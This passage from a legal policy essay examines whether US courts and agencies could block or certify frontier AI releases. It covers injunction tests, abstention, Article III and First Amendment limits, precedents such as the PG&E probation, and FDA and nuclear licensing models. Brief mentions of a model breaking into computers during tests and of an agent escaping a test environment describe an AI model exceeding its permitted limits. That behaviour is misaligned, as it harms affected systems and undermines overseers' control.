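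That ruling makes it harder to block a release over an unlikely catastrophe. Deaths from a biological weapon are irreparable, but if a model has a 1 percent chance of contributing to them, the harm isn't likely in the ordinary sense of the word. A plaintiff would have a better chance with a smaller harm that it can show is probable, such as break-ins by a model that has already broken into computers during tests.

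The developer would cite lost sales as its hardship, and the plaintiff would reply that a company can recover from a delay more easily than victims can recover from a disaster. It is harder to predict how a court would weigh the public interest. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court gave great weight to the Navy's need for realistic training, and a developer would similarly argue that a delay helps China and deprives hospitals of a tool for finding security flaws.

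The federal appeals court that covers California is a little more flexible about how likely the plaintiff must be to win. If the hardships tip sharply towards the plaintiff, "serious questions" about the merits can be enough, but the plaintiff must still show that irreparable harm is likely.

California's state courts weigh only the plaintiff's chance of winning and the harm to each side in the meantime. A private plaintiff ordinarily has to present evidence of "irreparable injury or interim harm", a rule the California Court of Appeal (2015) quoted from an earlier decision.

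Governments can get injunctions more easily. In 1980 IT Corporation opened a waste site under a county permit. The county later found that the permit didn't cover about two-thirds of the waste, and it asked for an injunction. Bird (1983), in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial*, wrote for a unanimous California Supreme Court that if the law specifically provides for injunctions and the government will probably win, the judge should presume that the public would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. If the defendant shows that the order would cause it "grave or irreparable" harm, the judge should then weigh the actual harms to both sides, together with how certain the outcome is.

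IT Corporation failed at the second step because it could still accept the wastes its permit covered, even though the order would cost it substantial revenue. A developer that must hold back one model but can still sell its older ones is in much the same position. A company under the nonprofits' proposed freeze would have a better argument, since it might never catch up with foreign rivals that had kept working.

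Bonta could claim the presumption because the Unfair Competition Law provides for injunctions. But Bird justified it by reasoning that a legislature that bans an activity has already decided the activity harms the public. California's legislature has never decided that about releasing a frontier model, and judges largely determine what counts as "unfair". The presumption would fit much better if a new statute banned releases without a certificate. The state would then only have to show that the developer had no certificate and was about to release the model.

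The aim of any such test, Bird wrote, is to minimise the harm that a mistaken temporary decision may cause. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge, turned the same idea into a formula in 1986. A judge should grant the injunction if

P × H<sub>p</sub> > (1 − P) × H<sub>d</sub>

where P is the chance that the plaintiff deserves to win, H<sub>p</sub> is the harm from wrongly refusing the order, and H<sub>d</sub> is the harm from wrongly granting it.

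Suppose releasing a model carries a 1 percent chance of a $500 billion disaster before the trial if the plaintiff is right about it. H<sub>p</sub> is then $5 billion. If the trial is six months away and each month of delay costs $1 billion, H<sub>d</sub> is $6 billion, and the judge should grant the order if P is above 6/11, or about 55 percent. If the chance of disaster is instead 10 percent, H<sub>p</sub> rises to $50 billion and P only has to exceed about 11 percent.

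Judges don't follow the formula mechanically, but it shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of court. Under California's balancing test, a very large harm can partly make up for a weaker case. Under *Winter*, a plaintiff with an 11 percent chance of winning should lose if the chance of disaster is 10 percent, however large the disaster.

A judge who grants a temporary injunction normally requires a private plaintiff to post a bond to cover the defendant's losses in case the order turns out to be wrong. For a frontier model, those losses could run to billions of dollars, which few nonprofits could cover, although the judge has some discretion over the size of the bond. California exempts its public bodies from the bond requirement.

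The speed of court proceedings is a problem for everybody. The judge in the waste case held hearings on nine days over three months and ruled about six months after the county asked the court to act. In an emergency, a judge can issue a restraining order within days, but would then have little time to understand the model. The developer would hold most of the evidence, and the plaintiff might not know that a release was coming.

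### Why a judge might decline to decide

The abstention doctrine lets California judges refuse to hear a claim under the Unfair Competition Law if it would draw them too far into making policy. The doctrine is probably the biggest obstacle to a court-ordered safety protocol in the state.

The leading example concerned nursing homes. A statute required at least 3.2 hours of nursing per patient per day, and a resident's family claimed that a chain of homes was providing less. *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (Kitching, 2007) upheld the trial judge's decision not to hear the case. The court reasoned that calculating the hours would have meant taking over the job of the state's health department, and that supervising the homes would have been an unnecessary burden when the department could do it. A developer will argue that if a judge could abstain when the legislature had set an exact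 number, she should certainly abstain when the question is whether an AI model's safeguards are "adequate".

Kitching also discusses a suit seeking a court order to make 17 insurers sell new homeowners' policies after the 1994 Northridge earthquake. The court refused, partly because it would have had to evaluate the risk each insurer was taking and whether each could stay solvent. A judge assessing five AI developers' safeguards would face a similar task, with less settled methods.

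Developers can also point out that SB 1047 would have banned unreasonably risky releases, but the governor vetoed the bill and SB 53 left the ban out. A judge who now imposed such a ban as a matter of "unfair competition" would be reviving a policy that had failed to become law.

The plaintiffs' best answer is that there's no regulator to defer to. The nursing homes had a department that could inspect them and revoke their licences, whereas no California agency can stop a company from releasing a frontier model. Several courts have treated this as important. In one appeal, the court held that abstention requires both complex policy issues and another way to resolve the complaint, according to a summary by InforMEA, a database of environmental law. A state commission had studied the problem, but the possibility that it would act later did not justify abstention. The 2013 appeal in *Acosta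 v. Brown* likewise confined abstention to complex cases in which the order sought would "uncommonly burden the court", according to The UCL Practitioner's *New opinion addresses economic abstention doctrine* (2013).

A court can sometimes hear a claim even when a regulator exists. In *Futterman v. Kaiser*, an appeals court let claims about mental health coverage continue because a finding against the insurer would not interfere with the regulator. The California Attorney General asked the court to make that ruling citable, saying it would help lower courts that were "struggling" with the doctrine (*AG Request for Publication*, 2023). In the San Diego case, an appeals court held in 2024 that a trial judge was wrong to abstain from deciding whether Kaiser kept accurate directories of its doctors. Horvitz & Levy's *A trial court may not abstain from adjudicating Unfair Competition Law* (2026)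 explains that the statute was clear and that the order sought would not need continuous monitoring.

A plaintiff should therefore ask for something the judge can measure against a rule that somebody else wrote, such as a statute or the developer's own published framework. The judge in the waste case had to interpret an ambiguous permit, and a judge could interpret an ambiguous safety framework in the same way, using the company's documents and testimony. Bonta's request for secure test environments and monitoring fits this approach reasonably well, although somebody would have to keep checking the monitoring. The nonprofits' request fits much less well. According to Hetzscholdt, they want to ban systems more capable than the best each company had on 12 November 2026, so the judge would have to decide how to compare models and then keep comparing them.

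Even with an outside certifier, the judge would have to choose the standard, which is the part of the decision that looks most like policymaking.

Abstention is also unpredictable. An appeals court overturns a trial judge's decision to abstain only if the judge abused her discretion, so two judges could decide similar suits differently and have both decisions upheld. Other states have their own versions of the doctrine, and OpenAI invoked a related federal one, the "political question" doctrine, in the Hawaii case.

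### Deciding a dispute and granting a licence

A judge who finds that a developer broke the law by testing models carelessly might order it not to release its next model until an independent assessor confirms that it has fixed the problem. The judge would be deciding a dispute between two parties, and the assessor's approval would be part of the remedy. A licensing system, by contrast, would require every developer to apply for a license before every release, even if no one had accused it of wrongdoing.

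Federal judges can block a release but generally cannot approve a safety protocol, because Article III of the Constitution limits them to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court applied this limit to licensing in *Federal Radio Commission v. General Electric* (1930). The commission had offered to renew General Electric's licence for a radio station, but with shorter hours. A statute let an appeals court in Washington, DC replace the commission's decision with its own view of what the public interest required, and that court restored the hours. The Supreme Court refused to review the result, reasoning that the lower court had been doing an administrator's work, which Congress could assign to courts in the District of Columbia but not to the Supreme Court.

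Congress then limited the lower court's review mainly to questions of law, and in 1933 the Supreme Court agreed to hear such a case. Congress could do the same for AI by having an agency grant or refuse the certificate and a federal court check whether the agency had followed the law and had evidence for its decision. Congress probably couldn't have ordinary federal judges read each safety case and decide for themselves whether the release would benefit the public.

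The limit isn't absolute. Federal judges used to grant citizenship, and in *Tutun v. United States* (1926) the Supreme Court accepted this as judicial work because the government could oppose each application and the judge applied legal criteria. Congress might try to write a release law the same way, letting a government lawyer oppose every application and giving the judge a definite test to apply. A requirement that the developer complete eight specified tests and the model stay below specified limits might be definite enough, but a requirement that the safeguards be "adequate" looks more like the vague public-interest standard in the radio case.

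Congress could also set up a special court outside Article III, as it did with the Tax Court. Its judges would not have life tenure, and Congress could require some of them to have technical training. The court could probably grant certificates, subject to review by ordinary federal courts, but it would differ from an agency mainly in its name and procedures.

State courts are not bound by Article III. Pennsylvania's judges granted liquor licences in the nineteenth century, and state supreme courts still license lawyers. A state legislature might therefore be able to have a court approve models, if the state's constitution allows it. Without such a statute, a judge has much less freedom. Kitching quotes an earlier ruling that courts "cannot assume general regulatory powers" over an industry "through the guise" of enforcing the Unfair Competition Law.

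Florida's request for third-party approval is somewhere between a remedy and a licence. Like a remedy, it arises from a real dispute, but an order that covered every future model, with no end date and no link to a proven violation, would be hard to tell apart from a licensing scheme. The judge could make the order less like a licence by limiting it to the dangers the state had proved and ending it once OpenAI had fixed them.

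### When code and model outputs count as speech

The First Amendment prohibits the government from abridging freedom of speech, and it binds judges as well as agencies. If releasing a model is a form of speech, any rule that delays or blocks a release becomes much harder to defend.

In the best-known precedent, from the 1990s, the government told Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, that he needed an arms export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel held that the restrictions on publishing it were unconstitutional. The court withdrew the 1999 decision for a rehearing that never finished, as the news outlet SAN (2026) recounts, though people often cite the decision as settled law. Later appeals courts have mostly treated code as partly expressive and partly functional, and have let the government regulate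 what the code does.

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) consider how the First Amendment applies to frontier models. Although they favour restricting dangerous models, they think it probably protects research papers and training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss with each other. They think it probably doesn't protect weights, because these are trillions of numbers that serve as instructions to a machine, and nobody uses them to express an idea to another person. Critics could reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so its working parts can't be separated from its expressive ones.

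No court has settled whether courts may block a release or approve a safety protocol. A company that lost access to Anthropic's models under the June export-control order sued the government, but SAN reports that the company argued only about what the export-control law covers.

Whether a model's outputs are protected speech is a separate question. In 2025, the Florida judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let product-liability claims go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person uses a model to write, as an extension of that person's own speech, without giving the model any rights. If courts do so, an order against a release would affect a great deal of lawful speech by future users, although those users could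 still write with other models.

After Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. SAN reports that Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary injunction in 2026 because she found that Anthropic would probably succeed in showing that the label was retaliation for its speech. A certifier who refused a model because its developer had criticised the government would face the same objection, even if model weights do not count as speech.

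The other ruling concerns forced disclosure, which every certification scheme needs. xAI challenged a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, arguing, among other things, that it compels speech. A federal judge declined to block the law while the case proceeded, and xAI appealed (Simpson 2026, *xAI v. Bonta*). A duty to show test results to a certifier in confidence should be easier to defend than a duty to publish them, because it reveals less to competitors.

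If a court finds that a release rule restricts speech, it next asks whether the rule depends on content. The government can defend a content-neutral rule by showing that it serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. A federal appeals court applied this test when it let Florida enforce its ban on social media accounts for children under 14, according to CBS News' *Appeals court lets Florida enforce social media ban for kids under 14*. A rule that singles out particular subjects must pass strict scrutiny, which requires it to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

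A safety certificate would probably involve both kinds of rule. Checking whether an agent breaks out of a test environment has nothing to do with the views it expresses, but checking whether a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen depends on the subject of the text. Mark and Scher think the government could justify that check too. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution. The eight states' demand that models be "aligned with human values" would be much harder to justify, because a certifier could use it to refuse to certify a model for the political views it expresses.

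### Why a speech licence needs a judge

An order that forbids speech before it happens is called a prior restraint, and American courts presume it is unconstitutional. In 1971, the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers and lost. Mark and Scher say the standard from that case requires proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

In 1979, the government won a court order blocking a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Another newspaper then published similar information, and the government dropped the case. A case over an open-weights model could end the same way if a foreign developer published an equivalent model. The 1979 judge also had direct evidence of what hydrogen bombs do, whereas the evidence about a new model would mostly be predictions.

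Licensing is a milder kind of prior restraint, and courts sometimes allow it if the procedures are right. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed a film in his Baltimore theatre without first submitting it to the state's censors, and Maryland convicted him even though it admitted that the censors would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Under Maryland's system, an exhibitor whose film was rejected had to start a court case and prove that the film was acceptable, with no assurance of a quick decision. The Court held that a censor must approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed period, that the censor has the burden of proof, and that the judge must decide promptly.

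If those rules apply to frontier models, a certifier could not keep a model off the market by doing nothing for six months, because silence would have to count as approval or lead quickly to a hearing. The government, not the developer, would have to persuade the judge. A law requiring approval before release would therefore work much like a power to block releases, combined with a short waiting period.

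The *Freedman* procedures may not apply to certification. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city did not need them for permits to hold large events in its parks, because the permit system was content-neutral. The city still needed clear standards and a route to court. A certificate limited to security and agents' behaviour might qualify for the same treatment, but one that also covered answers about biological weapons might not. Nobody knows how courts will classify model weights, so a legislature that wanted its law to survive would be wise to include the *Freedman* procedures from the start.

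A law might, for example, give the certifier 30 days from the day the developer submits a complete file. To delay the release further, the government would have to file a case, and a judge would have to rule within another 60 days. The law could require the developer to supply the test results, and pause the deadline while any were missing, but leave the government to prove that the results show an unacceptable danger. This would lose part of the advantage of pre-release approval, because a model whose safety was still uncertain after all the required tests would be released. The number of such models would depend largely on how demanding the tests were.

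## How courts have handled safety plans and dangerous technology before

A judge asked to hold back a frontier model would have no direct precedent, but American judges have ruled on other technologies that frightened people and that few lawyers understood. The best-known cases concern genetically engineered bacteria, a particle collider and a power company whose lines kept starting wildfires. They show how judges used evidence they had no training to assess, and what happened afterwards. But these cases are famous because they were unusual, so they can't show how often judges get such decisions right.

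### The engineered bacteria

In 1982 two Berkeley scientists, Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for permission to put altered bacteria on plots of potatoes, tomatoes and beans. Some bacteria that live on crops trigger frost. The scientists had engineered a version that didn't and hoped it would displace the natural kind and protect the plants. They needed NIH's approval because it funded genetic research at their university.

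NIH's advisory committee of scientists voted 7 to 5 for the original plan, with two abstentions, and NIH's director postponed a decision. After Lindow and Panopoulos cut the number of sites from six to one, the committee voted 19 to 0 in favour, and the director approved the experiment in June 1983.

Three environmental groups and two individuals then sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. They asked a judge to stop the Berkeley experiment and to bar NIH from approving any other release of engineered organisms. In May 1984, a week before the scientists planned to start, the judge did both. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC kept the order against the Berkeley experiment but lifted the wider ban, because NIH might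 still assess the other experiments properly.

The appeals judges read NIH's paperwork but called no experts and did not try to work out whether the bacteria were dangerous. In 1976 NIH had warned that engineered organisms might spread and multiply, and that ending an experiment would not then stop them. When the committee considered the Berkeley plan, it addressed this danger in one sentence of its minutes, stating that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival. A committee member had taken that sentence almost word for word from the scientists' application, and nobody had asked what the few surviving bacteria might do.

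The judges also noticed a contradiction. The university argued that chemically altered bacteria of the same type had done no harm, but the scientists had stressed in their application that the engineered bacteria would be more stable and better at competing.

A judge could review a frontier model's certificate in much the same way, by checking whether the certifier had dealt with every danger named in the developer's protocol and whether it had simply copied the developer's reasoning. That takes careful reading more than technical skill. But a court needs an official decision to review, and no official now decides whether to approve a frontier model. This kind of review also doesn't guarantee safety. The Act required NIH only to consider the danger, so NIH could have satisfied the court with a better document and let the same experiment go ahead.

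Courts have since reviewed assessments of germ laboratories in this way, with mixed results. In 1985 a judge found the Army's assessment of a renovated test building in Utah too conclusory, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Weinberger* (1985). But the court did not make the Army study possible future tests of genetically altered material, because any findings would have been speculative. In a case the government won, an appeals court accepted the safety assessment for a high-containment laboratory in California, including the part about a terrorist insider stealing a pathogen, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Tri-Valley CAREs v. U.S. Department of Energy* (2012). A judge could similarly review an assessment of the risk of an insider stealing a model's weights.

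George MacKinnon, one of the judges in the bacteria case, agreed with the result but warned that it would be a "national catastrophe" if suits like this one crippled genetic engineering. He could understand why the scientists had voted 19 to 0, since the altered bacteria were so similar to those already in the fields. NIH had invited comments on the experiment, and the groups that later sued had sent none.

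The campaigners sued again when the Environmental Protection Agency let a company, Advanced Genetic Sciences, test altered bacteria. A judge upheld the permit in March 1986, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). That ruling came nearly two years after the first injunction, and most frontier models would be obsolete after a delay that long.

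### The Large Hadron Collider

The European physics laboratory CERN built the Large Hadron Collider, under the border between Switzerland and France, to smash particles together at higher energies than any earlier machine. A few critics feared that it would create a tiny black hole that would grow and swallow the Earth.

In March 2008 Walter Wagner, a retired nuclear safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish journalist, sued in Hawaii to stop the collider from operating. Like the opponents of the bacteria, they relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, arguing that the US government had to assess the dangers because it had helped pay for the project.

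Physicists, two of them Nobel laureates, offered the court their views through the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), an advocacy group. They called the fears speculative and said the United States was paying only a tenth of the cost, so withdrawing its money would not stop the machine.

The courts resolved the case without having to weigh the physics. In *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), Judge Helen Gillmor of the US District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the case that September because the government's part in the project was too small for the Act to apply. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in August 2010, holding that Wagner had not shown a "credible threat of harm" and had sued the wrong party, since the US government did not control the collider, according to Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010).

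By the time the court dismissed the case, the collider had already reached half its full energy (Zyga, 2010, *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court*). If Wagner had been right about the danger, the ruling might have come too late to prevent harm.

Suits in Europe also failed. CERN's treaties gave it immunity from the Swiss courts, and the European Court of Human Rights rejected a request to halt the collider, sending a short email that gave no reasons. Plaintiffs in California don't face this obstacle, because the companies they are suing have no such immunity. But a foreign developer that published its model's weights might be as hard for courts to reach as CERN was.

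### Weighing a small chance of total loss

No court considered the merits, but in *The Black Hole Case*, law professor Johnson (2009) asked how a judge should decide such a suit. He thought artificial intelligence, among other technologies, might one day lead to another suit of this kind.

An obvious approach is to multiply the probability of disaster, P, by the loss it would cause, L. If the loss of the whole Earth counts as infinite, the expected loss is zero only if P is exactly zero, and infinite even if P is one in a trillion. Two physicists whose paper CERN relied on had said there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", which could describe either probability.

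Giving the Earth a finite price doesn't help as much as one might hope. Richard Posner, the judge who wrote the injunction formula, had done this for an older collider on Long Island:

net benefit = value of the research − cost of the collider − P × L

Posner valued the collider's research at $2.1 billion over ten years and put its cost at $1.7 billion. He estimated the chance of disaster over those ten years at one in a million and the loss from a disaster at $500 trillion. The expected loss from disaster is then $0.5 billion, which gives the collider a net loss of $0.1 billion. Johnson replaced two of these guesses with others he thought just as reasonable, $3 billion for the value of the research and $180 trillion for the loss from a disaster, which gives a net gain of $1.1 billion.

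Posner's estimated loss was fairly small because he valued each life at only $50,000, reasoning that people pay very little to avoid tiny risks. Johnson objected that a death is the same loss whether the accident that caused it was likely or unlikely. At the more usual $5 million per life, six billion lives are worth $30 quadrillion. With Posner's odds, the expected loss is $30 billion, which makes the collider look like a terrible idea.

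The rules on scientific evidence did not help much either. Before letting an expert testify, a federal judge can ask whether the expert's theory is testable, peer-reviewed and generally accepted. But no one could confirm the theory that the collider would destroy the Earth without letting it happen. General acceptance among physicists also counts for less when the dispute is about their own experiment.

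Johnson proposed that judges examine the people giving the safety assurances. A judge would ask whether the science was new or changing quickly, whether the work might contain errors in its data, calculations or software, whether group pressure could have led honest people to overlook a danger, and whether those giving the assurances had something to gain.

He thought CERN did poorly. In 1999 physicists had said that colliders would be too weak to make black holes for the foreseeable future, but two years later theorists calculated that CERN's Large Hadron Collider might make them. Physicists then argued that any black holes would evaporate, but a respected theorist questioned that in 2004. By 2008 the safety case rested on observations of certain dense stars, and everyone who wrote the two main papers behind it had ties to CERN. Physicists who assessed the Long Island machine had described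 a one-in-5,000 risk of destroying the Earth as "comfortable", a view most people outside physics would probably not share.

This approach suits courts because judges are used to assessing whether witnesses are biased and can order a company to hand over its emails. In a suit against OpenAI, a judge could compare what the company told the public with what its safety staff told each other. The warnings that two employees sent to executives before the Hugging Face attack are the kind of evidence Johnson meant.

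But the approach measures how far to trust an assurance, not how great the danger is. Johnson himself thought a disaster very unlikely and took no position on whether a judge should stop the collider. Almost every frontier developer would do badly on his questions because the science is young, most of the assessors work for the company, and a lot of money depends on the answer. A judge who blocked models on these grounds would block nearly all of them, including the safe ones. A more sensible response to a biased assurance is to order an independent assessment.

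Johnson also found a precedent for acting on a small chance of harm. In the 1940s a railway company in Kentucky asked a court to stop a coal company from removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above its tracks. The trial judge refused, partly because a landslide would kill people only if it happened at exactly the wrong moment. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1946, writing that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". No judge could apply that literally, because running trains at all risks human life. The case is also hard to use for a temporary injunction in federal court, because the Supreme Court later required, in *Winter*, that harm be likely.

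### Five years of supervising a power company

Of these cases, the criminal probation of Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the utility that supplies much of northern and central California, most resembles a judge overseeing a safety protocol. One of PG&E's gas lines exploded in San Bruno in 2010 and killed eight people, and in 2016 a jury convicted the company of six felonies (Claims Journal, *PG&E’s Criminal Probation to End Amid Ongoing Safety Worries*, 2022). The sentence included five years of probation under a federal judge, William Alsup, who could set conditions on how the company operated.

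Alsup soon had to deal with PG&E's failure to clear trees and branches that might fall on its lines. California law required the company to do this work, but it had neglected it for decades. Alsup describes the next five years in *Final Comments of District Court upon Expiration of PG&E's Probation* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2022).

After a series of fires in 2017, Alsup proposed that PG&E switch off any line threatened by uncleared trees before a windstorm. The company fought the proposal, arguing among other things that its customers depended on electricity. He backed down and only urged the measure, but PG&E later adopted it. In 2019, the first year of the programme, the company's local distribution lines started no fires despite severe storms. Photographs showed hundreds of trees and branches lying on the switched-off lines.

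After customers complained about the power cuts, PG&E loosened its criteria for shutting off lines so that more stayed on. Judge Alsup, who was supervising the company's probation, learned of this only afterwards. In 2020 a tree fell on a live line in a windstorm and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. If the shutoff programme had been a condition of probation, PG&E would have needed Alsup's permission to weaken it.

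Alsup ordered PG&E to hire and train at least 30 of its own tree inspectors because its contractors had done careless work. He later regretted not requiring more.

Alsup soon gained the expertise he had lacked. A court-appointed monitor reported to him on the company's work, PG&E responded, and he held hearings. By the end he could explain in detail how the 2021 Dixie Fire began. A tree had fallen on a remote line and cut off power to two of its three wires. The third stayed live and heated the tree for hours until it caught fire. PG&E knew early that something was wrong, and it could have switched off the line with almost no disruption, because the only customer still receiving power had a battery. Alsup thought the company should have weighed how bad a fire would be, even if a harmless explanation was more likely.

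He was also good at the everyday work of judging. On the day of the fire, a PG&E repairman twice told his dispatcher that a tree had started it. Nine weeks later, the repairman testified that lightning might have started it, but weather records showed at least a week of clear skies.

Still, Alsup wrote at the end of the probation that he "must acknowledge failure". By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires while on probation that destroyed or damaged 23,956 buildings and killed 113 people. He had invited federal prosecutors to ask for a longer probation, according to ABC10, but they declined, and it expired in January 2022.

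Six days later, a California agency awarded PG&E a safety certificate because the company had met the statute's requirements, according to the University of San Diego's *Despite Shortfalls, PG&E Exits Criminal Probation and is Awarded Safety Certificate* (2022). Earlier that month, Alsup had called the company "a continuing menace to California." If the requirements were too weak, PG&E could have met them and still been dangerous.

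Alsup blamed PG&E's "deep-rooted obsession" with keeping the power on, but Econlib's *Should Companies Be Deeply Obsessed with Helping Customers* replied that this is exactly what customers value. Alsup answered that PG&E could have kept nearly everyone's power on safely if it had cleared the trees.

Alsup's failure doesn't prove that court supervision is useless. PG&E began with decades of neglected work, and he thought it would need at least seven more years to catch up. Nobody knows how many fires there would have been without his supervision. He had also decided not to impose the most promising measure. He struggled mainly because he deferred to the company at a crucial moment, found out too late that it had weakened its protocol, and ran out of time.

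A judge supervising an AI developer could face the same problems, and they could arise faster. An overgrown tree takes years to become a hazard, anyone can see it, and the law plainly required PG&E to remove it. A developer can weaken a safeguard for millions of customers in an afternoon, and an outsider may see no difference. But the developer can also restore the safeguard that evening, whereas PG&E couldn't clear its backlog of trees in a year, however hard a judge pushed.

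### What courts have already ordered AI companies to do

Judges have begun to supervise AI safeguards, but so far on a small scale. In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. She said the chatbot had fed his delusions and helped him write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. OpenAI's safety system had flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity in August 2025, and the company had banned him. It upheld the ban on appeal, then lifted it the next day and apologised to him, according to her lawyers' filing, Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026).

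Her lawyers wanted OpenAI to keep him off all its products, check for new accounts, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and other possible victims of any threat, and hand over his chat logs. OpenAI suspended his account before the hearing. On 13 April, four days after she sued, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the logs by 17 April and to keep the account locked until 6 May, when he would consider a longer order. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports no other requirements.

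Kahn could act quickly because there was one identified victim and one identified user, the company had already taken the main step itself, and locking an account imposes almost no burden. He didn't have to know how a language model works. A judge deciding whether to order a company to hold back a new model would have none of these advantages.

The other example is a copyright suit in which music publishers alleged that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had reproduced their song lyrics. The two sides agreed that Anthropic would keep safeguards against this and that the judge could step in if they failed. The publishers seem to have been satisfied with Anthropic's existing safeguards, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic gives court authority to intervene if chatbot spits out song lyrics*. The judge treated that part of the dispute as settled and turned to whether Anthropic could train future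 models on the lyrics.

Under the agreement, the judge doesn't have to design safeguards or inspect them every month. The publishers have a strong reason to keep testing the chatbot, and if it prints a verse, anyone can compare the output with the song. This arrangement would be harder to copy for biological weapons. No private company loses royalties when a chatbot explains how to make a pathogen, so none has the same reason to test for it, and a judge would need an expert to say whether the explanation was right.

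### Ways to make up for a judge's lack of expertise

In a lawsuit over a model's release, each side would hire experts, and the judge might not know whom to believe. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal judges appoint their own expert. The expert must share any findings with both sides, who may question the expert under oath. In most civil cases, the parties split the cost as the judge directs. California judges have a similar power. The judge could ask the expert a narrow question, such as whether the developer's testers tried hard enough to get past the model's safeguards.

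Finding a neutral expert would be difficult. Johnson noticed that nearly every physicist who could judge the collider had a stake in it. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer, own shares in one, hope to be hired by one or campaign against them. A judge could appoint two or three experts with different backgrounds and require them to disclose their ties, although they might disagree.

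A special master can do more than an expert. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets a judge appoint one, in limited circumstances, to hold hearings, gather evidence and recommend findings. A master with technical training could read a developer's logs and decide within days whether a change had weakened its safety protocol, while a busy judge might take months. But if the company objects to a factual finding, the judge normally has to consider the question afresh, so a company could bring every technical dispute back to the judge by objecting to every finding. The parties pay the master, and the judge has to consider whether the expense is fair.

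Monitors check whether a company obeys a judge's order. PG&E's monitor described sloppy tree inspections and raised further concerns about the company's wildfire work in a final report, according to KQED's *PG&E Exits Federal Probation Despite What Judge Calls Five-Year 'Crime Spree'*. The monitor's reports gave Alsup much of what he knew, but they couldn't by themselves make PG&E shut off a power line. If a judge appointed a monitor for an AI developer, the order should say what happens when the monitor objects. For example, the developer might have to delay a release for ten days while the judge holds a hearing. The monitor would also need access to the company's systems, because a developer that chose which logs to hand over could hide its worst problems.

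A consent decree is a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce, including by holding the company in contempt. It can include requirements that the judge could not have imposed after a trial, because the company has agreed to them. California and OpenAI could, for instance, agree that an outside assessor must approve each new frontier model before release. The state would not have to prove that existing law requires this, and the two sides could write the standard together instead of leaving it to the judge.

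The company would bargain over that standard, and it would have little reason to accept a strict one if it expected to win in court. The decree wouldn't bind its competitors, so they could release their models while the company waited for approval. The tests written into a decree can also become outdated before it expires. Either side can ask the judge to change it if circumstances change significantly, but that means another round of argument. A decree also needs someone willing to enforce it. Alsup was willing to consider supervising PG&E for longer, but the prosecutors let the probation end.

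## Government agencies as certifiers

A government agency can examine every developer's models before release if a legislature has given it that job, while a judge has to wait for a lawsuit. The agency doesn't need to accuse anyone of wrongdoing first. No American agency has that job for frontier AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has it for new medicines and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has it for reactors, and both are natural templates for an AI certifier.

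### How drug approval works

In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. The next year Congress required companies to send the FDA evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it. If the FDA didn't object in time, normally within 60 days, the company could sell the drug.

Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had to work around that deadline in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. She repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the clock, until doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress reversed the default in 1962, so a new drug now stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and the company must also prove that the drug works.

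A drug company runs and pays for its own tests. Before the first human trial, it sends the FDA its laboratory results and its plan, and it can begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The FDA can therefore block trials, and it must also approve the drug before the company can sell it. An AI law could copy this by requiring a short waiting period before a company uses a capable model internally and full approval before release.

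When the trials are over, the company submits its data. FDA doctors and statisticians check the analysis, inspectors visit factories and trial sites, and the agency may consult outside advisers. The company has the burden of proof, so the FDA must refuse a drug if there isn't enough evidence that it is safe. A standard review takes about a year. The agency builds expertise because the same staff review applications from many companies and discuss trial designs with those companies in advance. Applicants pay for much of this work through fees, which are more than $4 million for a full application.

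If the FDA refuses to approve a drug, it tells the company what is missing. The company can supply it, appeal to more senior officials or ask for a formal hearing. It can also challenge a final refusal in a federal appeals court, where judges check whether the FDA followed the law and had substantial evidence for its decision. The judges don't decide for themselves whether the drug is safe.

### How nuclear licensing works

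A reactor licence depends on something closer to a safety case. The applicant submits a safety analysis that describes the design, the accidents that could happen and the systems meant to contain them. NRC staff question the applicant, and a separate committee of reactor experts reviews the staff's work. Under the traditional procedure, a company needs one licence to build the reactor and another to run it, so the NRC can object before any nuclear fuel is on the site.

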